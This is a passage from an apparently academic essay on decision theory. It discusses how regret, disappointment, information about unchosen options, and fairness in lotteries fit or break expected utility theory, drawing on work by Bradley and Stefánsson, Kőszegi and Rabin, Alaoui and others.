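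Koch and colleagues reply that the repair creates new problems. A utility function for life and death does not determine what utility to assign to a 5/6 chance of life. They give two extensions of the function that agree whenever survival is certain or impossible. The first favours the safer revolver, while the second gives −1/21 again. But the first always favours the option with the higher chance of survival, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects any choice between two options.

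The repaired function can also break independence. Suppose that in one situation the new treatment is certain to save a patient who would otherwise die, and in another it is certain to kill a patient who would otherwise live. The function gives the treatment 0.5 in the first situation and 0 in the second. In a mixture of 40% of the first and 60% of the second, the treatment lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 40%, so the function gives it 0 again. The mixture therefore ranks no higher than the second situation alone, although independence requires it to rank higher.

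Koch and colleagues also think the original rule can be reasonable elsewhere. With the same numbers, cash bail would prevent a rearrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it fails to prevent might choose release.

Gelman and Mikhaeil claim that such utilities violate the classical axioms. This is true if the only outcomes are life and death, but false if outcomes include what the other option would have brought. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that the advice about revolvers is sensible, since a player could satisfy all four axioms over the fuller outcomes and still keep the revolver that is more likely to kill him.

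### Choosing in a circle

Another objection is that agents with counterfactual utilities can have cyclic preferences. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three treatments for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
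| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a doctor who starts with no treatment switches whenever switching would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics would leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment, depending on which patients would have which results. Weak antibiotics would leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones. No treatment would leave between 2/3 and 5/6 better off than weak antibiotics, so the doctor would return to no treatment.

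Expected utility cannot produce such a circle, because it gives each option a single number. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Strong antibiotics are best if the six results are instead worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and not treating is best if they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

Sawant and Stensrud point out that the doctor's rule ignores how much each patient gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. But a rule that takes size into account can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three states are equally likely and three options have the following payoffs.

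| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent values an option at its average payoff minus its average regret. Falling short of the other option by 1 causes 1 unit of regret, and falling short by 2 causes 3, more than twice as much. Given a choice between X and Y, if the agent takes X, it falls short by 1 in states 1 and 2. Its average regret is 2/3, so X is worth 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33. If it takes Y, it falls short only in state 3, but by 2. Its average regret is 1, so Y is worth 2 − 1, or 1. The agent therefore chooses X over Y. In the same way, it chooses Y over Z and Z over X. Bell's formula gives this cycle for every positive λ.

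X, Y and Z are also the same lottery, since each offers a one-third chance of 1, of 2 and of 3. An agent who cared only about these payoffs and their probabilities would be indifferent between the three. The circle comes entirely from which payoffs of X, Y and Z occur together.

### What naming the menu repairs

If the outcome includes the menu, the contradiction disappears. The agent ranks "X, chosen over Y" above "Y, chosen over X", and makes similar comparisons for the other two pairs. There are then six outcomes to rank, three worth 1.33 and three worth 1, and the preferences among them don't form a cycle. Koch and colleagues answer Sawant and Stensrud in the same way.

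If all three options are instead available at once, and the agent compares its payoff with the best one it could have had, each option falls short by 0 in one state, 1 in another and 2 in the third. All three are worth 2 − 4/3, or about 0.67, so the agent is indifferent.

But the ranking changes when an option is removed. With all three available, Y is tied for best. Without Z, the agent strictly prefers X. If Y paid a tiny amount more in every state, the agent would choose Y from the full menu and X from the pair, although Y was available both times. Including the menu in the description of each outcome makes these choices consistent with one another, but it does not give the agent a single ranking of X, Y and Z that holds across menus.

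Koch and colleagues use the term "projection" for a way of deriving preferences between plain lotteries from preferences over the fuller outcomes. The pairwise choices above come from a menu-dependent projection, in which the agent compares an option only with others on the current menu. In a context-dependent projection, the agent compares each option on a fixed list with everything on that list, including options it cannot currently choose. Every option then has a single value, so pairwise choices cannot form a circle. With X, Y and Z on the list, the agent is still indifferent between X and Y when Z is unavailable.

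The drawback is that an unavailable option can decide the choice between two available ones. In an example from Koch and colleagues, option *a* pays 1 for certain, *b* has an even chance of paying 1, and *c* is listed but unavailable. The agent values *a* at 1 minus *c*'s payoff, and *b* at its own payoff. If *c* has a 1/4 chance of paying 1, *a* is worth 3/4 and *b* is worth 1/2. If *c* has a 3/4 chance, *a* is worth 1/4, so the agent chooses *b* and gives up a certain 1 for an even chance of it.

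Independence can also fail for the plain lotteries. Suppose *c* has the 1/4 chance and the agent values it at 5/8. The agent then ranks *a* above *c* and *c* above *b*. But *b* offers the same overall chance of 1 as a lottery that gives *a* with probability 1/3 and *c* with probability 2/3, so by independence *b* should rank between *a* and *c*.

A different regret function would not remove the problem. Koch and colleagues restate a result from earlier work on regret theory about agents who use the same utility function for every pair of options. Their pairwise choices are transitive for all lotteries, however the payoffs are paired, only if the part of the function that depends on both payoffs is the same whichever option they take. That part then cannot affect the choice. So an agent who compares only the options on the menu must either choose as an ordinary expected utility maximizer would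 or sometimes choose intransitively.

### Bradley and Stefánsson's alternative

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that what might have happened can affect the value of what did happen, but they think that redescribing outcomes explains too little. Someone who adds "with regret" to one outcome and "unfair" to another has used two unrelated labels and has not explained what about an option produces either feature. Bradley and Stefánsson look for a single account that covers both.

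They start from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the agent assigns value to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

Des(A) = the sum of Des(w) × Prob(w | A) over all possible worlds w.

In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The main constraint on preferences is that if A and B cannot both be true, the agent must rank "A or B" no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. The theory does not assume separability across states, partly because an act may change how likely the states are.

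Jeffrey had no account of propositions about what would have happened, and he expected that nobody would find one. Bradley and Stefánsson describe each possibility by a list of worlds, ⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩. The first, w, is the actual world, and the others are the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions, such as that the agent had chosen differently. They assign probabilities and utilities to whole lists, so "I took the risk and won nothing, and the other option would have guaranteed me a prize" can be less desirable than "I took the risk and won nothing, and the other option would have guaranteed me nothing". That difference is enough for someone who chooses A and D to be maximizing desirability.

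Expected utility rules this out by requiring ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability across states in 1952. He argued that because a coin cannot land both heads and tails, the prizes for tails should not "contaminate" a choice between prizes for heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this is an argument for ethical actualism, and that separability does not follow from it.

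An agent can satisfy either ethical actualism or separability without satisfying the other. Suppose a woman gets a small, fixed amount of satisfaction from each dollar that a coin toss would have paid if it had landed the other way. She violates ethical actualism because she cares about what never happened, but she satisfies separability because which prize she would like for tails does not depend on the prize for heads. Now suppose that someone else cares only about what actually happens, and knows that exactly one of two boxes holds a prize. She accepts ethical actualism but violates separability, because how much she hopes that she would win by opening the left box depends on whether she would win by opening the right one. Knowing either fact tells her the other.

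Bradley and Stefánsson's main theorem is that desirability takes the form of expected utility only if the agent satisfies both principles and also treats what is actually true as probabilistically independent of what would have been true otherwise. Treating them as independent is unreasonable in the case of the boxes, because anyone who opens one and finds it empty should conclude that the other would have held the prize. They infer that rationality does not require an agent to maximize expected utility.

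Whether regretful agents maximize expected utility depends partly on what "expected utility" means. For Bradley and Stefánsson, it requires the desirability of an act to divide into separate contributions from separate states, even when outcomes are described coarsely. A defender of expected utility could apply it only to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requirement would still hold for those outcomes and would be no more reasonable. Koch and colleagues count any probability-weighted average of ũ as an expected utility, even though ũ takes in what did not happen. The disagreement is therefore partly verbal, but a more substantial difference is that the two theories require the agent to rank different things.

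### Whether anything still counts as inconsistent

If an outcome can include anything, an agent can describe any set of choices as consistent. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. He can say that "tea, when I could have had coffee" is a different outcome from "tea, when I could have had cocoa", so he hasn't contradicted himself. If outcomes are described in enough detail, none occurs twice, and transitivity and independence don't rule out any set of choices.

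One answer is Broome's rule, which requires the man to point to something about the menu that is worth caring about. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake can do this. She will choose the medium slice over the small one when a large one is also on the plate, and the small one when it isn't. She has a good reason to treat "the medium slice" and "the medium slice, when it was the largest" as different outcomes. The man with the tea probably has no such reason. But people who disagree about what is worth caring about will also disagree about who is consistent, and no formal test can decide between them.

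Fixing the form of the utility function before looking at the choices also helps. Bell's formula has one adjustable number and cannot produce A and D when a single ball settles both options, so people who choose A and D in that case are evidence against it. The fifth axiom of Koch and colleagues and its weaker version also restrict what the agent may care about. Particular theories like these rule out some behaviour, even though the general framework may be compatible with almost any.

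Bradley and Stefánsson say that their theory escapes the objection because it extends Jeffrey's theory in a principled way and requires preferences between all the new propositions to obey his axioms. But an agent can satisfy those axioms with any utilities over the lists of worlds, however odd, so Bradley and Stefánsson also need some view about which unrealised possibilities it is reasonable to care about.

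### Ranking lotteries that cannot exist

The axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that give a single outcome for certain. If "nothing, though I might have won" is an outcome, completeness requires the agent to compare getting it for certain with getting $10 for certain. But someone who is certain to get nothing could not have won, so there is no such lottery to compare. Savage's theory has a similar problem, because it requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Broome called this the rectangular field assumption, and Bradley and Stefánsson report that he noticed his own proposal conflicts with it.

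This objection does not rule out some redescriptions. An option can lead with certainty to "nothing, when the other option would have paid $1 million", as when an agent takes an empty envelope while the other envelope holds the money. Even N* can be certain, if someone knowingly turns down a sure million for nothing. Any payoff from the chosen option can be combined with any payoff from the rejected one, but the chance of winning in the chosen lottery has to match the lottery the agent actually holds. An outcome can therefore include regret without contradiction, but not disappointment that depends on the real chances.

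An agent who cares about the uncertainty of a lottery has a related difficulty. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe one who values $100 at 1 and nothing at 0, and deducts 10% from the expected value of any lottery because it is uncertain. A 60% chance of $100 is then worth 0.54. Suppose instead that the agent has an even chance of $100, and otherwise gets a ticket with a 20% chance of $100. The overall chance is still 60%, but the value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18), or 0.531, because the agent makes the deduction twice. This breaks the rule that a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

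Koch and colleagues' outcomes include payoffs but not probabilities, yet their theorem still requires some strange rankings. The agent has to evaluate policies that nobody could carry out, because they require knowing every option's payoff before choosing. It also has to compare choices made in different situations, such as taking a safe option when the alternative would usually have won and taking it when the alternative would usually have lost.

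Without comparisons across situations, the agent's preferences still have a utility function, but adding any function of the payoffs (y₀, y₁) to it leaves every preference unchanged. We can infer from these preferences how much better one option is than another in given circumstances, but not whether losing is worse when the other ticket won than when it lost too. This information is enough to choose between the options at hand, but it leaves out what a regretful person would probably say she minds.

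Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem more directly, because it never requires the agent to rank an impossible proposition. This gives an agent who cares about the real chance of winning a reason to prefer Jeffrey's theory. Such an agent could also use a theory like Gul's, which does not assume the independence axiom.

Someone who cares about what she believed can avoid the problem in another way. The woman whose ticket never went into the drum expected to win but was certain to get nothing, so the outcome "nothing, after expecting to win" can be certain if the expectation is mistaken. But she could never knowingly choose such a lottery, because knowing about it would remove the expectation.

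## Allowing for what the agent is told

How much a player regrets drawing the white ball may depend on whether she ever learns that it was white. The usual statement of Allais's problem doesn't specify whether she does. In *Ignorance, Bliss, and Rationality Re-Redux*, a post on The Big Questions, Landsburg describes two ways to run the draw. In one, the player sees her ball. In the other, she draws it blindfolded, and the organiser truthfully tells her what she has won but not the ball's colour.

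Under B the blindfold makes no difference, because only the white ball pays nothing and a player who hears that she has won nothing knows the ball was white. Under D, 90 balls pay nothing and 89 of them are red. A blindfolded player who loses can tell herself that the ball was probably red, in which case C would have paid nothing either.

### The urn with a blindfold

Suppose that u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 1.2. If a player wins nothing, regret lowers her utility by 2b², where b is her probability that the other option would have won.

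| Option | Value if she sees the ball | Value if she learns only the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.1198 |

Only D's value changes. If she sees the ball, there is a 1% chance that it is white, in which case b is 1. This lowers D's value by 0.02, from 0.12 to 0.10. With the blindfold on, every losing ball leaves her with b = 1/90 and a loss of 2/8,100. She has a 90% chance of that loss, so it lowers D's value by only about 0.0002. She therefore chooses A and D with the blindfold, and A and C without it.

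Other numbers would not let her take A and D when she sees the ball, because regret alone never leads to that pair when one visible ball settles both options. Landsburg reaches the same verdict, that a taste for ignorance excuses A and D only if the colour stays hidden. (Disappointment could still excuse the pair.)

Her utility function is belief-dependent, meaning that it assigns a number to a prize together with a belief. Winning nothing has a utility of −2 if she is certain that the other option would have won, and almost 0 if she gives that a probability of 1/90. If the outcomes include her beliefs, she maximises expected utility in both versions of the draw, but if they are only sums of money, she violates independence whenever she wears the blindfold.

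A reader of Landsburg's post suggested a simple test of whether ignorance explains the choices: let the white ball pay one cent instead of nothing. Anyone who took D and wins a cent then knows that the ball was white, even if she was blindfolded. D's value drops to 0.10, and the player above should switch to C. Landsburg called the idea brilliant and said he would put it to his next class. The reader suspected that some people would still take A and D, because a person who wins a cent can console herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. Someone who finds comfort in that is thinking about her poor odds, which suggests disappointment rather than regret.

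### Why the cost has to be curved

If regret lowered her utility by 2b instead of 2b², the blindfold would not benefit her. With the blindfold on, each of the 90 losing balls would lower her utility by 2/90, an average loss of 0.02 over the whole draw. Without it, the white ball would lower her utility by 2 and the red ones would not lower it at all, so the average loss would also be 0.02. D would be worth 0.10 either way.

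The two averages agree because of a rule about beliefs. Let W be the claim that the other option would have won, and let m₁ to mₙ be the messages the player might hear. If she knows how the organiser picks the message, then

P(m₁)P(W | m₁) + … + P(mₙ)P(W | mₙ) = P(W).

Her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, average to her current belief. If her utility falls in proportion to her belief, only this average affects her expected utility, so she has no reason to seek or avoid information. If her utility falls with the square of her belief, one strong belief lowers it more than many weak ones that add up to the same amount. Information can spread her possible beliefs apart, so she would rather not know.

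The curve can also bend the other way. If regret lowered utility by 2√b, a belief of 1/90 would lower it by about 0.21, nearly ten times as much as if the reduction were proportional to belief. D would be worth −0.07 with the blindfold and 0.10 without it. A player like this feels strong regret over small possibilities and would pay to see the ball.

Landsburg's post begins with a similar case. In an alleged tradition, one randomly chosen member of a firing squad gets a blank, so that no shooter knows he contributed to a death. This might show only that each man in a squad of six prefers a 5/6 chance of firing a live round to being certain he fired one. To test whether the men value ignorance, Landsburg would let them choose between the blank and a rule that excuses one man at random before the others fire live rounds. Each man's chance of firing a live round is 5/6 under either rule. If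 his distress equals the square of his belief that he fired one, it averages about 0.69 with the blank and 0.83 with the other rule. If it equals the belief itself, it averages 0.83 with both.

### Experiments on finding out

A person might instead mind the fact that the other option would have won, whatever she believes about it. If that fact lowers her utility by 2, her expected loss is 2 times its probability, the same as if the loss were proportional to her belief. Honest news about the rejected option would never change her choices. If people choose differently when they expect such news, that is evidence that their beliefs matter to them in a way that is not simply proportional.

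Another of Landsburg's readers proposed a game show that makes the prediction easy to work out. A computer separately draws the results of an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and each result is sealed in its own envelope. The contestant picks one envelope, and the host may then open the other. The values for a contestant with the squared cost are as follows.

| What the host reveals even if she rejects it | Value of the $1 million envelope | Value of the $5 million envelope |
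|---|---|---|
| Neither envelope | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| The $5 million envelope | −0.068 | 0.098 |
| The $1 million envelope | 0.092 | −0.078 |
| Both envelopes | −0.068 | −0.078 |

Her best choice is the envelope that the host would open anyway, because then she never learns what was in the other. If he would open both, she would rather not play.

Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, tested this kind of prediction with pairs of gambles, one riskier than the other, that people found about equally attractive. Subjects always expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose, and the experimenters varied whether they also expected to learn the result of the one they rejected. Subjects tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn either way, whether it was the riskier or the safer one. Dislike of risk alone cannot explain this, since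 it would favour the safer gamble in both cases. Zeelenberg, in *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*, makes the same point about a wider set of studies, in which anticipated regret led people to take risks as well as to avoid them.

Later experiments moved beyond matched gambles. Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) studied investment decisions in *Consequences of regret aversion-2*, and Inman and Zeelenberg studied purchases. In the shopping study, more people picked the riskier product when they expected to find out how it performed, and fewer did when they expected to find out about the safer one. The effect grew with the cost of switching products later. Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli (2016) tracked people's eyes as they chose between lotteries, sometimes expecting to see only their own result and sometimes the results of both lotteries. Their eye movements before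 choosing were consistent with anticipating regret, though they also clearly took account of expected values.

Two Dutch lotteries allow a test outside the laboratory. In the National State Lottery, players buy numbered tickets, and someone who stays out never learns what her number would have been. In the Postcode Lottery, the ticket number is the player's own postcode, which has four digits and two letters. A household that did not play can therefore find out that it would have won, perhaps from its neighbours. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004) reports four studies comparing the two lotteries. The first, based on 100 street interviews in Tilburg and Uden, confirmed that the Postcode Lottery can arouse regret. In the second, 200 members of a representative national panel expected to regret not playing the Postcode Lottery more than not playing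 the State Lottery if they would hear about their neighbours' prizes. If they would not hear, they expected to regret both equally. The third study repeated this result and found no difference between the lotteries in envy or jealousy, which might otherwise have explained it.

The fourth study included 200 Postcode Lottery players and 200 State Lottery players. Anticipated regret influenced the decision to play the Postcode Lottery but not the State Lottery. Because the players had chosen their own lottery, the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that assigns people to conditions. It is still useful alongside the laboratory work, where the stakes are small and many of the choices are hypothetical.

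*New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who found that people may feel less regret when they can see the option they rejected than when it stays uncertain or unknown. A cost like 2√b would produce this pattern. So would a habit of overrating options they never see, though people's beliefs would then no longer average out to the truth. Either way, the squared cost cannot describe everyone.

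### News before the draw

News can also arrive before the prize is decided. Suppose an agent's chance of winning $100 is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. It can find out which before the draw but cannot act on the information. As before, it weights disappointment by 0.5 and elation by 0.2, so a chance p of the prize is worth 100p − 30p(1 − p).

Without the news, the agent has a 50% chance, which is worth 42.5. With the news, the lottery is worth either 7.3 or 87.3, which average 47.3, so the agent should want to know. The deduction for disappointment at the draw is largest at even odds, so news that moves the chance towards 0 or 1 reduces it.

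That calculation assumes that the news itself does not hurt. But bad news lowers the agent's expected winnings from $50 to $10, and good news raises them to $90. With the same weights, bad news subtracts 0.5 × 40 = 20 and good news adds 0.2 × 40 = 8, for an average loss of 6. Being told is then worth 41.3, and the agent would rather wait.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, build a theory around feelings of this kind. Their agent gets utility from what it consumes and also from changes in its beliefs about what it will consume, and it minds bad news more than it enjoys good news. News about something still to come counts with a weight γ between 0 and 1, compared with a weight of 1 when the event arrives. In the $100 example the news is then worth having if 47.3 − 6γ is more than 42.5, which means that γ must be below 0.8. Kőszegi and Rabin's general condition,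 for two equally likely results and a signal that is right with probability q, is

γ < 2(q − ½).

Here q is 0.9. If q were 1, the early signal would remove all uncertainty, and the agent would want it at any γ below 1 and be indifferent at γ = 1. If q were 0.6, the news would reduce the later deduction by 0.3 but add a deduction of 1.5γ, so the agent would want it only if γ were below 0.2. For any γ above zero, some news is too weak to be worth hearing.

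Such an agent therefore dislikes getting its news in pieces. An encouraging first report raises expectations that a second may disappoint, and the pleasure of the first does not make up for the pain of the second. Kőszegi and Rabin prove, for results with two possible values, that combining two signals into one always helps if this delays neither of them. Learning everything immediately is at least as good as any other schedule.

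In 2009 they knew of no experiment in which people were asked directly about piecemeal news. They drew indirect support from a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, in which subjects repeatedly decided how much of $2 to bet. Each bet lost with probability 2/3 and otherwise won two and a half times the stake. Some subjects decided and saw the result every round, while others decided for three rounds together and saw only the total. Those who saw every result bet much less. A later study found that most of the effect came from how often people saw results rather than how often they could change their bets. When another team ran essentially the same experiment with professional traders, the gap was wider than among students.

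In the theory, the agent compares its old and new beliefs percentile by percentile, the worst prospects with the worst and the best with the best. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a fan who thinks she has an even chance of spending 0 or 100 minutes with Johnny Depp, and then learns that it will be 20 or 80. Her average is still 50, but she feels a gain of 20 minutes at the bottom and a loss of 20 at the top. Since losses weigh more than gains, the news hurts her. A theory that compared only averages would predict that the news has no effect on her.

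### Theories of delay and doubt

Kőszegi and Rabin derive the taste for early or late news from loss aversion. Older theories build it in. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus let an agent care about when it learns a result, even if it has no use for the information. Their theory gives up the assumption that only the overall probabilities of a two-stage lottery matter, and it applies independence separately to each period. In the simplest case the agent has two utility functions, u for uncertainty that ends early and v for uncertainty that ends late:

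value if it learns early = the expected value of u(x)

value if it learns late = u(c), where v(c) = the expected value of v(x)

Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting $0 or $100, with u(x) = √x and v(x) = x. Learning the outcome early is worth 5. Learning it late is as good as a sure $50, which is worth √50, or about 7.07, so the agent prefers to learn late. If u and v are swapped, learning early is worth 50 and learning late is worth 25, so the agent prefers to learn early.

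Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's psychological expected utility theory (2001) counts the agent's feelings while it waits as part of the outcome. The agent's beliefs about the future determine its present state of mind, such as how anxious it is, and it maximises expected utility over these states of mind together with what finally happens. A patient whose anxiety grows with the square of her chance of being ill will avoid a test that cannot help her, while one whose anxiety grows with the square root will ask for it. These feelings can also make an agent want to change its plans. A woman may choose a safe investment so that she can sleep during the coming year. Just before the results come in, she no longer has a year of sleep to protect and would rather switch to a risky investment. If she foresees this at the start, she may sleep less well during the year.

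Both theories assume that the agent eventually finds out. In *The value of useless information*, Alaoui (2008) considers an agent who never does. He adapts an example of Savage's in which a host has served his guests an omelet and doesn't know whether it was good. The host may prefer to know or not to know, even though nothing he does later will depend on the answer.

Alaoui argues that adding "observed" or "unobserved" to the description of each outcome does not allow for this. If the host is already certain that the omelet was good, he learns nothing by observing it, so "good, observed" and "good, unobserved" must have the same utility. The same holds for "bad, observed" and "bad, unobserved". Knowing and not knowing then have the same expected utility whatever the chance that the omelet was good, so the host has to be indifferent between them. Adding a single outcome called "in doubt",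 with one fixed utility, also fails, because the value of doubt should vary with the chance that the omelet was good. It should approach the value of a good omelet as that chance approaches 1, and the value of a bad omelet as it approaches 0.

This argument rules out a label with only two values, but not an outcome that includes the belief itself. "A good omelet, which he is 60% sure was good" can differ in utility from "a good omelet, which he is certain was good", because certainty fixes the utilities only where the host is 0% or 100% sure. The regret penalty 2b² works this way. But a host whose beliefs match the chances can never be certain to get the first of these outcomes, so this approach again requires lotteries that cannot exist.

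Alaoui avoids the problem by treating a lottery that the agent will never see resolved as a prize in its own right. A 60% chance of a good omelet, never resolved, is something the host can receive for certain. Alaoui keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence for lotteries over this larger set of prizes. He adds an axiom that observing what one already knows for certain has no value, and drops the rule that only overall probabilities matter. Preferences that satisfy these axioms have the form

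W = q₁u(z₁) + … + qₙu(zₙ) + r₁u(H(f₁)) + … + rₘu(H(fₘ)),

where each q is the chance of an observed outcome z, each r is the chance of an unresolved lottery f, and H(f) is the observed outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as f.

The axioms say little about H. One could also assume independence for the unresolved lotteries, which gives the same mathematics as Kreps and Porteus's two functions, except that the uncertainty is never resolved instead of being resolved late. Alaoui thinks this would exclude some natural preferences. Someone who has done a task badly, passably or well, and will never learn which, may prefer any such doubt to knowing that he did passably. He may also prefer equal chances of all three to an even chance of the two extremes. The three-way lottery is a mixture of that even chance and the certainty of having done passably, and under independence a mixture cannot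 be better than both of its parts. Alaoui therefore lets the agent weight the probabilities of unresolved outcomes according to how good the outcomes are.

Alaoui's main real example is Huntington's disease, an incurable illness that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. Symptoms begin, on average, between the ages of 35 and 55. Studies find much less demand for prenatal tests than for tests of one's own status, and some people who are willing to learn about themselves do not want to learn about their unborn child. A parent who declines the prenatal test may never find out, so Alaoui interprets the refusal as a preference for remaining uncertain rather than just delaying the news. But the test carries a small risk of miscarriage, and its result can affect decisions about whether to continue the pregnancy and how to raise the child. These refusals are therefore weaker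 evidence that people prefer not to know than refusals by people who could not act on the news.

### Ignorance and deception

An agent who likes doubt may give up money to stay in it. In another of Alaoui's examples, a man is equally likely to be talented or not, and chooses how hard to work at a task that pays $100 if he succeeds. He doesn't mind effort, and he values money at its dollar amount. Talent counts as 0 or 100. He values a talent of t at 20√t if he knows it, and at 20 times the square root of its average if he doesn't.

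| Effort | Chance of success | What the result reveals | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | Success proves talent; failure lowers its chance to 1/4 | 166.7 |
| Medium | 1/2 | Nothing | 191.4 |
| High | 2/3 | Failure disproves talent; success raises its chance to 3/4 | 182.1 |

He chooses medium effort and gives up a one-in-six chance at $100 to avoid learning about himself. Psychologists call this self-handicapping, and economists have often explained it by assuming that agents deceive themselves or forget selectively. Alaoui's agent does neither. Because he reasons correctly from everything he sees, he can avoid learning about himself only by controlling what he sees.

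The agent must also be unable to work out what she has not been told. One of Landsburg's readers objected that a blank kicks less than a live round, so the shooter can tell which he fired. Another replied that at one execution in the United States the squad reportedly used a wax bullet to imitate the recoil. An agent can also learn something from not being told. If the organiser of the urn tells losers the colour only when it is red, a loser who hears nothing knows that her ball was white, even though she was blindfolded.

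For the same reason, only credible information changes what a prize is worth. Suppose the organiser kindly tells every loser that the ball was red. If the player knows he does this, she learns nothing from it, and her belief that C would have won stays at 1/90, as if he had kept quiet. Under B he cannot console her, because she already knows the colour from not winning the prize.

If she believes his lie, it helps her, even if no honest information could. With a penalty of 2b, D is worth 0.10 under every truthful arrangement. When a loser wrongly believes that her ball was certainly red, b is 0 and D is worth 0.12, which is more than C. The rule that beliefs average out to their present level assumes that she knows how the messages are produced, and here she does not. So she has a reason to want someone to deceive her, but she cannot knowingly arrange it, because she would not believe a lie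 she had ordered. The lie also does not change her choice, because as long as she expects the truth, she values D at 0.10 and takes C.

Theories differ on whether an agent may hold mistaken beliefs because they are comfortable. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by requiring an agent's beliefs to fit the plans it will actually carry out and the real chances of what follows. They contrast this with models in which the agent may choose its beliefs, such as one by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. Such an agent enjoys pleasant expectations but loses by acting on them, much as the pessimist described earlier enjoyed the draw more but would have sold a good ticket for $10.

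### "You will never find out"

To learn whether someone cares about a fact or only about her beliefs, people often ask whether she would still mind if she never found out. Alaoui observes that many people do not want to know whether children made the goods they buy. Suppose a shopper can pay $5 more for a shirt made by adults, and nobody will ever tell her anything further about it. If she pays, she may care about the children. But she may also be paying for a belief, since she will remember her choice and think well of the shirt whenever she puts it on. Ruling out later news does not by itself separate these motives, because she still knows what she chose.

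A cleaner test has the shopper choose between two futures, in both of which she forgets that she had a choice. In one, adults make the shirt but she comes to believe that children did. In the other, children make it but she believes that adults did. If she cares only about the facts, she picks the first, and if she cares only about what she believes, she picks the second. If she cares about both, the amount of money it takes to change her choice shows how much weight she gives to each.

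No one can run this experiment properly, so it yields only answers to a hypothetical question. Observing ordinary choices cannot always replace it. For example, one player may mind the fact that the other option would have won, while another feels regret in proportion to her belief that it would have. The two make the same choices in every arrangement in which no one lies to them, and differ only in what they would want a liar to tell them.

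The answer affects how much an outcome has to include. If the shopper cares about facts alone, the outcome need only include who made the shirt, and she can apply ordinary expected utility without knowing what anyone will tell her. She has no reason to pay to avoid learning the truth, unless the news would affect what she or somebody else does. If her utility is a curved function of her beliefs, as the feedback experiments suggest, a complete description of a choice must also include what she will learn, when, and whether she will have reason to believe it.

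## Caring about the chances other people had

The agents described so far cared about their own chances and the news they would receive. Someone who hands out a good can also care about the chances she gives other people. This concern is hard to reconcile with expected utility, even when no money is involved and nobody feels regret.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for ranking options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. An impartial observer must rank them this way if the observer and every member of society satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the observer is indifferent whenever all the members are. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected with the case of an observer who has one indivisible good for two people and would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either.

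In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Ann gets it and Bob dies. Bradley and Stefánsson think most people would find this less bad if they learnt that a fair lottery had decided who got the kidney, because Bob would at least have had a chance to live.

Let u(Ann) and u(Bob) be the observer's utilities for the two results. The toss has an expected utility of ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob), which cannot exceed the larger of the two. If both utilities are 1, the toss is worth 1. If they are 1 and 0.9, it is worth 0.95, which is less than the utility of giving the kidney to Ann. An observer who maximises expected utility may still toss a coin to break a tie. But one who would go to some trouble to find a coin, or would still toss it if Ann's prospects were slightly better than Bob's, cannot be maximising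 expected utility over who gets the kidney.

The preference also violates separability across states, as a table of who gets the kidney makes clear.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Give it to Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Toss with the sides swapped | Bob | Ann |

The first two rows differ only on tails, so an observer who prefers the toss to giving the kidney to Ann prefers Bob to Ann on tails. The last two rows differ in the same way, so by separability she must prefer giving the kidney to Bob over the swapped toss, even though the swapped toss is as fair as the original.

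Some theories that allow Allais's choices do not allow Diamond's. The philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 theory, for example, adds an attitude to risk to the agent's utilities and probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in this theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize. Dislike of risk can explain why someone avoids a lottery, but not why Diamond's observer prefers one to any of its prizes.

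### The mother's coin

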